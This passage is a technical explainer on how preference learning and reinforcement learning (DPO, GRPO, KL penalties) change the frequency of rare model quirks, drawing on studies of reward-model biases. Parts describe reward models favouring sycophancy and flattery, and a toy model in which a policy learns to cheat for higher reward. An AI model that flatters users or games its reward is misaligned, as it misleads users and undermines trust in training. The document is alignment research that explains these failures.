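They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the two-feature example. Their central condition, feature coverage, is that any response, including a new one, can be expressed almost entirely as a combination of the directions in which features vary among responses to the training prompts. The remainder must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts.

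Under these conditions, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves it. The rate does not worsen with more features, but the constants in the bound depend on how evenly the training prompts cover the feature directions. Li and colleagues found the expected pattern in simulations with 24 and 32 feature dimensions. They also proved that ordinary gradient-based training can reach the same rate if it runs long enough.

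This result and *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* do not contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions:

| Assumption | *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the reward | Any function | Weighted sum of fixed features |
| Reward used in training | Learned from data, and possibly wrong on rare responses | The true reward |
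| Link between seen and unseen responses | None required | Nearly all features of new responses appear in training |
| Type of guarantee | Must hold for every reward model that fits the data | Holds with high probability over the choice of prompts |

The second row matters most here. Li and colleagues give the policy true rewards on a limited set of prompts and study how well it handles new ones, not whether a few noisy comparisons would reveal those rewards. Their proof supports the claim that a policy can generalise from limited training, but it does not rule out a case like the nautical phrases, which got a weight of 0.85 from seven lucky wins. They also warn that their bounds may miss risks when human preferences are not linear, and that biases in the covered features will carry over to the deployed model.

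Feature coverage also distinguishes new combinations of familiar features from new features. If raters have compared clear answers with unclear ones, and separately compared answers in Indonesian, the reward model has some basis for scoring a clear Indonesian answer. But if nautical language has its own feature direction and no compared response mentioned ships, the remainder is large and the condition fails.

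In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated a case where generalisation helps. They created 100 responses described by 16 shared features and generated 10,000 comparisons among only the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both reinforcement learning and DPO still raised the best response's probability, because they had learned from the comparisons which features were valuable.

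### Why DPO leaves unseen responses less constrained

DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the recorded pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and raters compared only A and B. One policy gives A a probability of 72%, B 28% and C almost nothing. Another gives A 36%, B 14% and C 50%. The ratio of A to B is the same in both, so the DPO loss is the same, even though half of the second policy's output is a response that nobody judged.

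The difference would affect reinforcement learning. The second policy would generate the third response in about half of its rollouts, so the reward model would score that response, perhaps wrongly, and the KL penalty would reflect the policy's departure from the starting model. DPO applies that penalty only through the recorded responses.

Song and colleagues formalize this contrast in a theorem. They assume that each method has learned accurate rewards on average over the starting model's responses. A guarantee for DPO then requires *global* coverage, meaning that the data must cover every policy that training could produce, while one for reinforcement learning requires only *local* coverage, of policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. Either way, the performance loss is at most proportional to the relevant coverage coefficient times the square root of the average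 squared reward error. Their counterexample for DPO resembles the one above. The policy gives both covered responses slightly too little probability, and the missing probability goes to a third response that the starting model never generates.

Local coverage offers limited protection against rare quirks. If the data in the earlier table came from the starting model, the trained policy has a KL divergence of only 0.49 from that model, but it is 50 times as likely to give the nautical answer. Song and colleagues note that the largest ratio of trained to starting probability can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence, so a small KL divergence alone does not guarantee a good policy.

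They also simulated 500 responses that shared no features and provided comparisons for only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although nothing in the data indicated whether those responses were good.

Real language models lie somewhere between the two simulations, because their responses share many features but not all. Song and colleagues observed the drift in practice when they compared ordinary DPO, on a summarisation task, with a version that added a KL penalty calculated on the policy's own fresh responses. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the penalty cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50%. These figures concern drift in general, not any particular quirk.

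### Features that raters like and features that coincide with them

Preferred answers can contain more of a feature because raters like it, or because it tends to accompany something else they like. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes the factors that determine a response's true reward from others, such as length or style, that may merely accompany them. A robust reward model should give the same score when only the accompanying factors change.

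Researchers can test this by changing only one feature of a response and checking whether people and reward models favor the same version. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions had the same side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the version that each of four reward models scored higher. All four models were trained on the same public collection of preferences.

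The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The features differed greatly:

- **Lists:** The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed. Disagreement was only about 15%. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, the response with a list had won 65.5% of the contests in which only one response had it. Raters really do seem to like lists, at least for the short factual questions in this test.
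- **Jargon:** The response with jargon had won 54.4% of such contests in the training sample. When only the jargon changed, people liked it less than the training data suggested, and the reward models disagreed with them more than half the time. This looks like an accidental correlation, perhaps because answers with more technical terms also tend to contain more expertise.
- **Vagueness:** The reward models again disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, and often preferred many broad claims to a few specific ones.
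- **Flattery:** The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but not always in the same pairs. Language models acting as judges were much keener, choosing flattery about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

Across the five features, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues interpret this as reward models amplifying small imbalances in the data. Part of the amplification comes from how the test counts choices. A win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a weight of only 0.18, but a reward model that had correctly learned that weight would still choose the jargon version every time if nothing else differed. This cannot explain why the models rewarded features people disliked. A small, constant bonus can also still influence reinforcement learning.

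Overused words are a harder case, because raters seem to like some of them slightly. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 scientific abstracts written in 2020. One was the pretrained base model, and the other had also gone through instruction and preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the other's. The further-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those words were also more frequent in its text than in the original human-written abstracts.

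To test whether raters could have caused this, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and similar length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that had become more common, and the other contained few. They excluded "delve" and other well-known examples. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where companies often hire preference workers, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless participants. The abstracts with more of the words won 52.4% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.1.

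The 52.4% figure does not show why people chose those abstracts. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text. In that case the preference is real in the data, but raters might not endorse it on reflection. Other stylistic differences between the abstracts may also have contributed. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", it won only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs, which fits the explanation badly. Participants in 2025 may have recognised the word as typical of AI, or raters' liking for it may never have caused its rise.

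*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* takes a different approach and looks inside a reward model of about 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers extracted 32,000 features from each of six layers. They estimated each feature's effect on the score using the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score gaps, then removed the 300 most influential features one at a time to measure their effects directly.

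Some features were sensible, such as one for staying on topic, but others were superficial. Web addresses and the phrase "I don't know" lowered the score. The score rose when the response told the user "You're right" and admitted a mistake, and also when "Thank you. No problem!" was added to a correct answer about the capital of France. In one test, made-up web addresses scored worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

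A reader of the study counted web addresses in the training data. In 199 comparisons only the preferred response contained one, and in 940 only the rejected response did. These comparisons make up about 0.7% of the dataset, and a model with only this feature would give it a weight of $\ln(199/940)$, or −1.55. Raters may have rejected many of those answers because the links were false, in which case the reward model learned to penalise links in general. But nobody asked the raters for their reasons, and 199 comparisons went the other way. The counts for "I don't know" were closer, with 165 comparisons where only the preferred response contained it and 230 where only the rejected response did.

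This reward model was small and weak, and the test prompts were short and artificial, so it may have behaved more sensibly on ordinary responses. Removing the features also did not explain all of the score differences. But better models still have related problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found biases in length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found new biases towards the styles of particular models and the order of answers. The style bias is especially relevant to quirks, since a quirk can be part of a style that the reward model favours. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists further examples from other research, including redundant whitespace and invented supporting details, and argues that such biases usually occur together.

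Automatic searches can find some of these links without anyone suspecting them first. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, for surface features that predict the labels. The program recovered the effects of length and formatting, and found a very strong link between the labels and apologetic wording in refusals. In the section on precise instructions, it tested 95 candidate features and found none that predicted the labels. There may have been no link to find, or the program may have had no way to express it.

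More data of the same kind may not help. In simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that standard reward models improved only marginally as comparisons increased from 200 to 2,000, because the additional examples reinforced their reliance on accidental features. In the two-feature example, if every nautical answer also named the correct cause and no plain answer did, even a million comparisons could not establish how much each feature contributed to the preference. A few comparisons between nautical answers with the wrong cause and plain answers with the right one would be far more informative.

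## How reinforcement learning changes the frequency of a quirk

A reward model that has mistakenly learned to favour nautical phrases only scores what the policy writes, so the harm depends on how reinforcement learning uses those scores. One formula gives the prevalence a quirk would reach if training fully optimised its objective, and another describes how quickly the prevalence changes during training. For rare quirks, the two formulas lead to very different conclusions.

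### Where training would end

Under the KL-penalised objective, as in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Suppose a nautical phrase adds $b$ points to the reward of any response and is otherwise unrelated to reward. Every nautical response then gets an extra factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. The rescaling affects all responses equally, so it cancels out of the odds, which are the probability that a response shows the quirk divided by the probability that it doesn't:

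$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the quirk's prevalence in the starting model and $p^*$ its prevalence in the best policy.

Take a bonus of 0.2 points, equivalent to a 55:45 preference for nautical answers. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds are multiplied by $e^4$, or about 55, and a prevalence of 0.1% becomes 5.2%. The result is very sensitive to $\beta$:

| KL weight $\beta$ | Change in odds | From 0.1%, with a bonus of 0.2 | From 0.1%, with a penalty of 0.2 |
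|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 0.15% | 0.067% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 0.73% | 0.014% |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 5.2% | 0.0018% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 times | 96% | 0.0000045% |

Without a KL penalty, as in many recent recipes for reasoning models, even the smallest bonus would put a nautical phrase in every response. The last column shows that if the reward model slightly penalises a quirk, full optimisation nearly eliminates it.

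### Why the KL penalty hardly resists a rare quirk

The penalty is an average over all the policy's responses, so a large change in a rare response costs very little. Suppose a quirk's prevalence rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Each quirky response is now ten times as likely as before, which adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to its own term. But only one response in 1,000 shows the quirk, so the average rises by just 0.0023. The other responses have become slightly less likely, which takes off 0.0009. The KL divergence is

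$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999}\approx 0.0014$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At $\beta = 0.05$ this costs 0.00007 points of reward. A bonus of 0.2 on the additional 0.09% of responses brings in 0.00018 points, more than twice as much.

A tenfold rise in one rare quirk is also too small a change to notice in the total. The summarisation model that Song and colleagues trained ended 49 nats from its starting point, even with an extra penalty on its fresh responses. The rise would add about one part in 35,000 to that figure.

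The penalty eventually stops the growth, because each doubling of the odds subtracts another $0.69\beta$ points from a quirky response's score. It therefore limits how many times more common a quirk can become, whatever its starting level. With the same bonus and $\beta$, a quirk found in one response in a million also becomes 55 times as common.

### When the reward for a quirk varies

A real quirk would rarely earn the same bonus everywhere. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case. They were studying sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied, but their results apply to any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't. The odds of the behaviour are multiplied by

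$$\frac{m_1}{m_0}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{behaviour present}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{behaviour absent}\big]}$$

where both averages are over the starting model's responses to one prompt. (Their paper uses $\beta$ for the reciprocal of the penalty weight.) The exponential gives most of the influence to the highest-scoring responses, so a quirk can spread even when the reward model dislikes it on average.

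Suppose all plain answers to a prompt score 0. Nine in ten nautical answers score −0.1, perhaps because the phrase is awkward, and one in ten scores +0.3 because it fits well. The average nautical answer scores −0.06. With a strong penalty of $\beta=1$, the odds of a nautical answer fall by 5%. With $\beta=0.05$, they rise 40-fold, because the policy learns to write the kind of nautical answer that scores well.

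When the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to its starting point, Shapira and colleagues show that only the average rewards matter. The change in prevalence is then approximately

$$p_0(1-p_0)\,\frac{\bar r_1-\bar r_0}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without the behaviour. A behaviour that the model almost never shows, or almost always shows, barely changes under this formula. The approximation is poor for heavily rewarded quirks, though. For the nautical phrases with a bonus of 0.2 and $\beta=0.05$, it predicts a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, a tenth of the true end point.

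Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophancy by adding a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user had challenged the model's first answer and asked "Are you sure?"

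They then tested whether these gaps predict the effect of optimisation, using best-of-N selection, which generates N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction of change, but best-of-N only selects among answers and never updates the model, so it can make a quirk at most N times as common. If 0.1% of a model's answers are nautical, 6.2% of sets of 64 contain at least one nautical answer, and no selection rule can raise the prevalence above 6.2%.

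The researchers also compared a PPO-trained model with its SFT starting point. The PPO model was more sycophantic overall, even though the rewards favoured correction on most prompts. This may be partly because the prevalence of a rare behaviour can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose a nautical phrase starts at a prevalence of 0.1% on every prompt, and earns a bonus of 0.2 on 35% of prompts and a penalty of 0.2 on the rest. With $\beta=0.05$, its prevalence rises to 5.2% on the first set of prompts and drops almost to zero on the others. The overall prevalence is then 1.8%, 18 times the starting level.

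Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in rewards back to raters. With unlimited comparisons that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward favours a behaviour exactly when its average log-odds of winning are positive, counting only pairs in which one response shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. A behaviour can therefore win most of these pairs and still get a lower average reward, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if sycophantic responses win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 2% of the time in the rest, they win 54% overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative. This would help against a quirk that occasionally produces a terrible answer, but not against one that is only ever mildly annoying.

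By the same analysis, the smallest correction that stops a behaviour from increasing is to subtract $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every response that shows it. For a constant bonus of 0.2, the correction is 0.2. In the example where most nautical answers were awkward, it is 0.185, so developers would have to penalise nautical answers further even though the reward model already scores them below plain answers on average. Developers can apply the correction only if they already know about the behaviour and can detect it reliably.

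### How fast a quirk changes

Developers stop training long before the policy reaches the exact optimum, so the speed of change matters as much as the end point. Reflection needed to predict this speed for Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the SFT model gave a good indication of later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could change the prevalence of a behaviour dramatically. Borrowing an idea from population genetics, the team predicted the change from how common a behaviour was at the start and how well it was rewarded:

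$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $p$ is the prevalence of the behaviour.
- $L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of its odds.
- $t$ is training time, counted in batches.
- $g$ is the selective advantage, or how much more reward responses earn with the behaviour than without it, measured in standard deviations of the rewards within a group.
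- $\kappa\eta$ is a single constant that describes how fast a given training recipe learns.

The equation follows from GRPO's updates, which are proportional to each rollout's advantage. A behaviour's total push in a batch is therefore its share of the rollouts times their average advantage. Suppose 10% of rollouts are nautical and they score one standard deviation above the plain ones, so $g=1$. The group average is then 0.1 standard deviations above the plain score, which gives nautical rollouts an average advantage of 0.9 and plain ones −0.1. The push is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ on nautical rollouts and $0.9\times(-0.1)=-0.09$ on plain ones, and the log-odds move by the difference, 0.18, times $\kappa\eta$. If only 0.1% of rollouts are nautical, the difference is 0.002, about a ninetieth as much.

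A positive $g$ makes a behaviour more common and a negative $g$ makes it rarer. When $g$ is close to zero, the equation predicts that prevalence stays at its post-SFT level, although it can still change by chance.

The selective advantage can also grow during training even if the bonus stays the same. A bonus of 0.2 gives a $g$ of 0.4 when rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the answers become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.1, $g$ rises to 2 and the quirk spreads five times as fast at the same prevalence. In the extreme case, 15 answers in a group of 16 have identical scores and the other gets a bonus for a nautical phrase. GRPO's standard formula then gives that answer an advantage of 3.9, however small the bonus.

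### How well the equation predicts real training

Reflection measured $p$ and $g$ before reinforcement learning began, using a few dozen groups of scored responses. It estimated $\kappa\eta$ from one completed run and reused that value for other runs. The largest test used a related equation for the reward, $dR/dt=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Under this equation, rewards rise quickly while responses differ in quality and more slowly as their quality converges.

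Across 318 post-training runs, the gains predicted by this reward equation had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler predictor, which used only the ceiling on each gain (the best reward the starting model could reach in several attempts), had a correlation of 0.46. This is good evidence that a constant fitted to one run carries over to others, but it doesn't directly test the equation for how common a behaviour is.

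Reflection tested the prevalence equation on undesirable behaviours that its automatic graders could detect. The equation predicted whether each behaviour would increase or decrease under different reward functions, using the same constant and only measurements from the start of training. The team used such predictions to design changes that suppressed rigid answer templates and unnecessary formatting.

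Both of those behaviours are easy to detect and probably common, but the method would have trouble with a rare quirk. Suppose "a few dozen groups" means 40 groups of 16 responses, or 640 responses in total. A quirk with a prevalence of 0.1% would be absent from such a sample more than half the time, and there would then be no data for estimating $g$.

Measuring $g$ well does not explain why a behaviour earns more reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses that question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the framework with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and verified it on several reinforcement learning setups. They argue that discussion of how traits spread has been mostly qualitative, and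 that measurements would give people a common way to test competing explanations. They aim to find the pressure responsible for a misaligned trait so that developers can change that pressure.

### Why rare quirks escape correction

Halving the prevalence of a rare quirk requires a change of about −0.7 in its log-odds, however rare it is. In Beam's equation, the log-odds of a rarer quirk change more slowly because the policy produces fewer examples to penalise. In groups of 16, a quirk with a prevalence of 10% appears in about four groups out of five. At 0.1%, it appears in one group out of 63, and the other 62 contain no direct evidence about it.

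To see the effect on training time, let $c=2\kappa\eta|g|$ and assume that it stays constant. Since $dp/dt=p(1-p)\,dL/dt$, the prevalence of a penalised quirk follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-c\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Solving this gives the number of batches needed to halve it:

| Starting prevalence | Prevalence after halving | Batches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5/c |
| 10% | 5% | 12/c |
| 1% | 0.5% | 100/c |
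| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1,000/c |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 10,000/c |

If $c=0.1$ and training lasts 1,000 batches, a penalised quirk that starts at 10% falls to about 1%, while one that starts at 0.1% falls only to 0.09% under the same penalty.

The common quirk doesn't disappear either, because training corrects it more slowly as it becomes rarer. After a long run of $t$ batches, its prevalence is approximately $1/(ct)$, so each tenfold reduction, such as from 1% to 0.1%, takes ten times as much total training. A quirk can therefore persist even when the reward model correctly penalises it, because the policy rarely displays it.

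A quirk can take longer to remove when it is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose the nautical phrases appear in half of the answers to one prompt in 500 and nowhere else, so the overall rate is still 0.1%. Each group of answers to such a prompt gives a clear signal, but these groups are so rare that halving the quirk takes about 2,400/c batches, more than twice as many as for a quirk spread evenly over all prompts. This assumes that training on other prompts has no effect on the quirk.

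The same arithmetic delays the growth of a rewarded quirk. Starting from 0.1%, it reaches the following levels if nothing restrains it:

| Prevalence | Batches since the start |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500/c |
| 1% | 900/c |
| 10% | 1,000/c |
| 50% | 1,010/c |
| 90% | 1,030/c |

The first doubling of the quirk's frequency takes almost half of the total time, while the rise from 10% to 90% takes less than 3%. A developer who checked halfway through would find the quirk in two out of a thousand responses and might reasonably consider it stable.

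Starting prevalence therefore has a large effect. With $c=0.1$ again, 1,000 batches raise a rewarded quirk from 1% to about 16%, but they raise a quirk with the same selective advantage that starts at 0.1% to only 0.11%. The rarer quirk would need around ten times as much training to start spreading quickly.

### Why the end point and the path look so different

At the optimum, a mild penalty almost eliminates a rare quirk, while on the way there the quirk hardly changes. Both results follow from the same objective. Suppose training changes only how often the quirk appears and that this begins at log-odds of $L_0$. Ordinary gradient ascent then pushes the log-odds in proportion to

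$$p(1-p)\big[\,b-\beta(L-L_0)\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the bonus and the second comes from the KL penalty. They balance when $L-L_0=b/\beta$, which is the end point given earlier. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both terms, so it affects how fast training approaches that point but not where the point is. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it scales both terms down to about a thousandth of their size.

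This makes growth faster than correction, even though the end points are symmetrical. The change speeds up as the quirk becomes more common and slows down as it becomes rarer. Suppose $\beta=0.05$ and the starting prevalence is 0.1%, and let $c$ now describe the speed at the start, before the KL penalty begins to slow the change. With a bonus of 0.2, the quirk needs about 1,500/c batches to reach 4%, which is 93% of the way to its end point in log-odds. With a penalty of 0.2, moving the same distance in the other direction, down to 0.0024%, takes about 210,000/c batches.

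The end point of training is a better guide for behaviours that are already fairly common, or for very long training with a stable reward. For a quirk that appears in one response out of ten thousand, the path of training is usually more informative, and it predicts that the quirk's frequency will change very little in either direction. A rewarded quirk is more worrying because anything that makes it more common also makes it grow faster.

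### Rare actions in a controlled experiment

Beam's equation treats each behaviour as separate, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) studies what happens to rare actions in actual networks. The experiments used a rare action that was useful, so they are most relevant to quirks that earn extra reward.

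They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written-out games. In a typical game, the player must open a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. The key normally opens the chest four times out of five, but in about 5% of cases the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch, from one in 23 such decisions to one in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise.

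When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions in the training games, the models learned it in nine of ten runs with small groups. When it appeared in one in 232 decisions or less often, they learned it in none of the 90 runs. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning reduced the small probability that the models originally gave the hammer by a quarter to a half.

Beam's equation would have predicted slow growth here, because switching after two failures earns more reward on average. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that the key usually works, so the policy kept being rewarded for using it and became more likely to use it even where the hammer was better. Updates to responses that do not contain a rare behaviour can therefore make that behaviour rarer, or presumably more common.

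The runs were also nearly all-or-nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine tested rules, such as the one for the chest, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because success with the other rules had taught it the general habit.

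Whether a run took off depended mainly on how many groups contained at least one attempt that switched and won. If one attempt at problem $i$ has a chance $q_i$ of doing so, the expected number of successful groups with $N$ attempts each is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

with a problem that appears twice counted twice. The researchers calculated this number from the model before reinforcement learning. In 400 runs, about 35 expected successful groups gave an even chance of taking off. About 10 gave a one-in-ten chance, and about 80 a nine-in-ten chance.

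The formula explains why larger groups were less effective for the same total number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only one in ten with groups of 256. At that size, the attempts covered only 400 problems. The lock had changed in about 20 of them, so at most about 20 groups could succeed, and a second winning attempt in the same group added little. Showing each of the same 400 problems eight times instead of once made all ten runs take off.

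With more training, models also learned an action that had seemed impossible to learn. When the models that had seen the switch in one decision out of 232 got four or eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. The count also suggests that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer.

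Beam's equation implies a similar trade-off. A rewarded quirk takes off when the product of its starting prevalence, the number of batches and $c$ approaches 1, so halving the starting prevalence doubles the number of batches required. The experiment's results are also consistent with the KL penalty's weak effect on rare behaviours. With a strong penalty, runs needed about 50% more successful groups to take off, but they still did.

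The models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and their world had a vocabulary of 108 words. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues warn that the threshold of 35 is specific to this world and recipe. Chat training also differs in using graded scores, so a nautical answer can gain an advantage without being the only success in its group, though it still has to appear in the group.

Reflection had the same need for early examples, on a much larger scale. It wanted Beam to decline factual questions it could not answer, but the starting model rarely did so, and the company concluded that the behaviour had to be present before reinforcement learning could strengthen it. It therefore added to SFT a set of examples in which 66% of the responses declined to answer. For reinforcement learning, it discarded questions on which all 16 sampled responses earned the same reward, because the model could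 not have learned from them. Confident errors then became less frequent during training, while accuracy on questions the model could answer stayed roughly stable.

SFT examples can give an unwanted quirk the same head start. If they happen to raise a rewarded quirk from 0.1% to 2% of responses, Beam's equation predicts that it will reach half of all responses in 57/c batches instead of about 1,010/c.

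## How a quirk that earns no reward can spread by chance

A quirk can become more common without earning any reward itself. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a phrase that has no effect on the score can still become more likely because it happened to appear in high-scoring answers, or less likely because it happened to appear in low-scoring ones.

### One score for the whole response

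Suppose a prompt asks how much flour a bakery needs for 12 loaves, and a program gives a reward of 1 for the right number and 0 for any other. The policy writes eight answers and gets six right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong answer an advantage of −1.73. In one of the eight answers, the policy writes halfway through the working that the first attempt "has run aground".

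If that answer is right, training reinforces the phrase with the same advantage, +0.58, as the correct multiplication. If it is wrong, training discourages the phrase three times as strongly.

The two cases balance on average if the phrase is equally likely to appear in any of the eight answers. Its expected advantage is then (6 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73)/8, which is zero apart from rounding. But a rare phrase may appear only a few times in a whole run. If it appears once in each of four such groups, there is a 32% chance that all four answers containing it are right, in which case training only reinforces it. If it appears once in each of 400 groups, its average advantage will typically be within about 0.05 of zero.

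Chance matters most when a phrase has no link to whether the answer is correct. If a phrase appears more often in correct answers, it can spread without luck, even though it earns no reward itself. Suppose the policy tends to write "has run aground" when it abandons a faulty calculation and starts again, and that answers with such a restart are right 90% of the time, against 75% for the others. The program gives no reward for the phrase, yet answers that contain it earn 0.15 more on average, about a third of a standard deviation. This selective advantage would make the phrase spread steadily, as if the program rewarded it.

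### Two equally good ways to succeed

In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published a toy model of this situation, in which the policy chooses among three actions. Two succeed and earn the same reward, and the third fails. Geodesic's example is a coding task that a model could complete in a happy state or a distressed one. Here the two successes can be a plain correct answer and a nautical one.

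Each action $i$ has one adjustable number $\theta_i$, and its probability is $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. Training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward changes each number at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

which is how often the policy takes the action, times how far its reward lies above the average. Let success earn 1 and failure 0, and let $f$ be the probability of failure. The average reward is then $1-f$, so both kinds of success have an advantage of $f$. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

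$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{plain}}}{\pi_{\text{nautical}}}=f\,(\pi_{\text{plain}}-\pi_{\text{nautical}})$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as plain successes are more common and some failures remain. The more common kind of success therefore extends its lead, even though it earns no more reward than the other kind. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic.

Solving the equations for a policy that starts with 45% plain successes, 5% nautical ones and 50% failures gives the following path:

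| Failures | Plain successes | Nautical successes | Nautical share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 86.5% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 97.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

If the starting figures for the two kinds of success were reversed, the nautical answers would reach 97.8% instead. So the exact gradient increases a neutral quirk's share of the successful answers only if most of them already have it, and reduces the share of a rare quirk.

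Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, so the estimate depends partly on chance. Suppose that the two kinds of success are equally likely and that a batch of eight rollouts contains six successes. They will split 5 to 1, or more unevenly, about 22% of the time. With a 5–1 split, the more common kind gets five times as large a push, because each success has the same advantage. That makes it more likely to dominate the next batch as well. When Geodesic simulated many runs from an evenly balanced start, the runs ended with very different mixtures. Larger batches and smaller training steps narrowed the spread.

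A more common behavior can even grow faster for a time than one that earns more reward. Geodesic also simulated a policy that could do a task faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. If the policy starts with 40% faithful attempts, 10% cheating and 50% failures, the average reward is 0.42, so the push is 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.15 for faithful attempts and 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.06 for cheating. Faithful attempts grow faster at first, but with enough training the policy always ends up cheating. A common quirk that slightly lowers the reward could also spread temporarily in this way.

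Geodesic says that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. As one experiment, it suggests fine-tuning a model on examples whose reasoning calls code bugs "goblins", running reinforcement learning with a reward that does not depend on this habit, and measuring how much of the habit remains.

### Why the Beam equation predicts no change

Under the Beam equation, a quirk with no selective advantage stays at its starting prevalence. The equation compares all responses that contain the phrase with all that do not. If the phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, both sets have an average advantage of zero, so training reinforces neither. Geodesic's model has no failures that contain the nautical phrase, so successes with and without it both score above the average, and the more common kind is reinforced more.

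Adding nautical failures to the toy model brings the two predictions closer. Suppose each of the four combinations has its own adjustable number, and the phrase starts out in the same fraction of successes and failures, less than half. Training still increases plain successes faster than nautical ones, but it also suppresses plain failures faster than nautical ones, because there are more of them. When half of all answers succeed, the two effects at first cancel exactly. The phrase becomes rarer when most answers succeed and more common when most fail.

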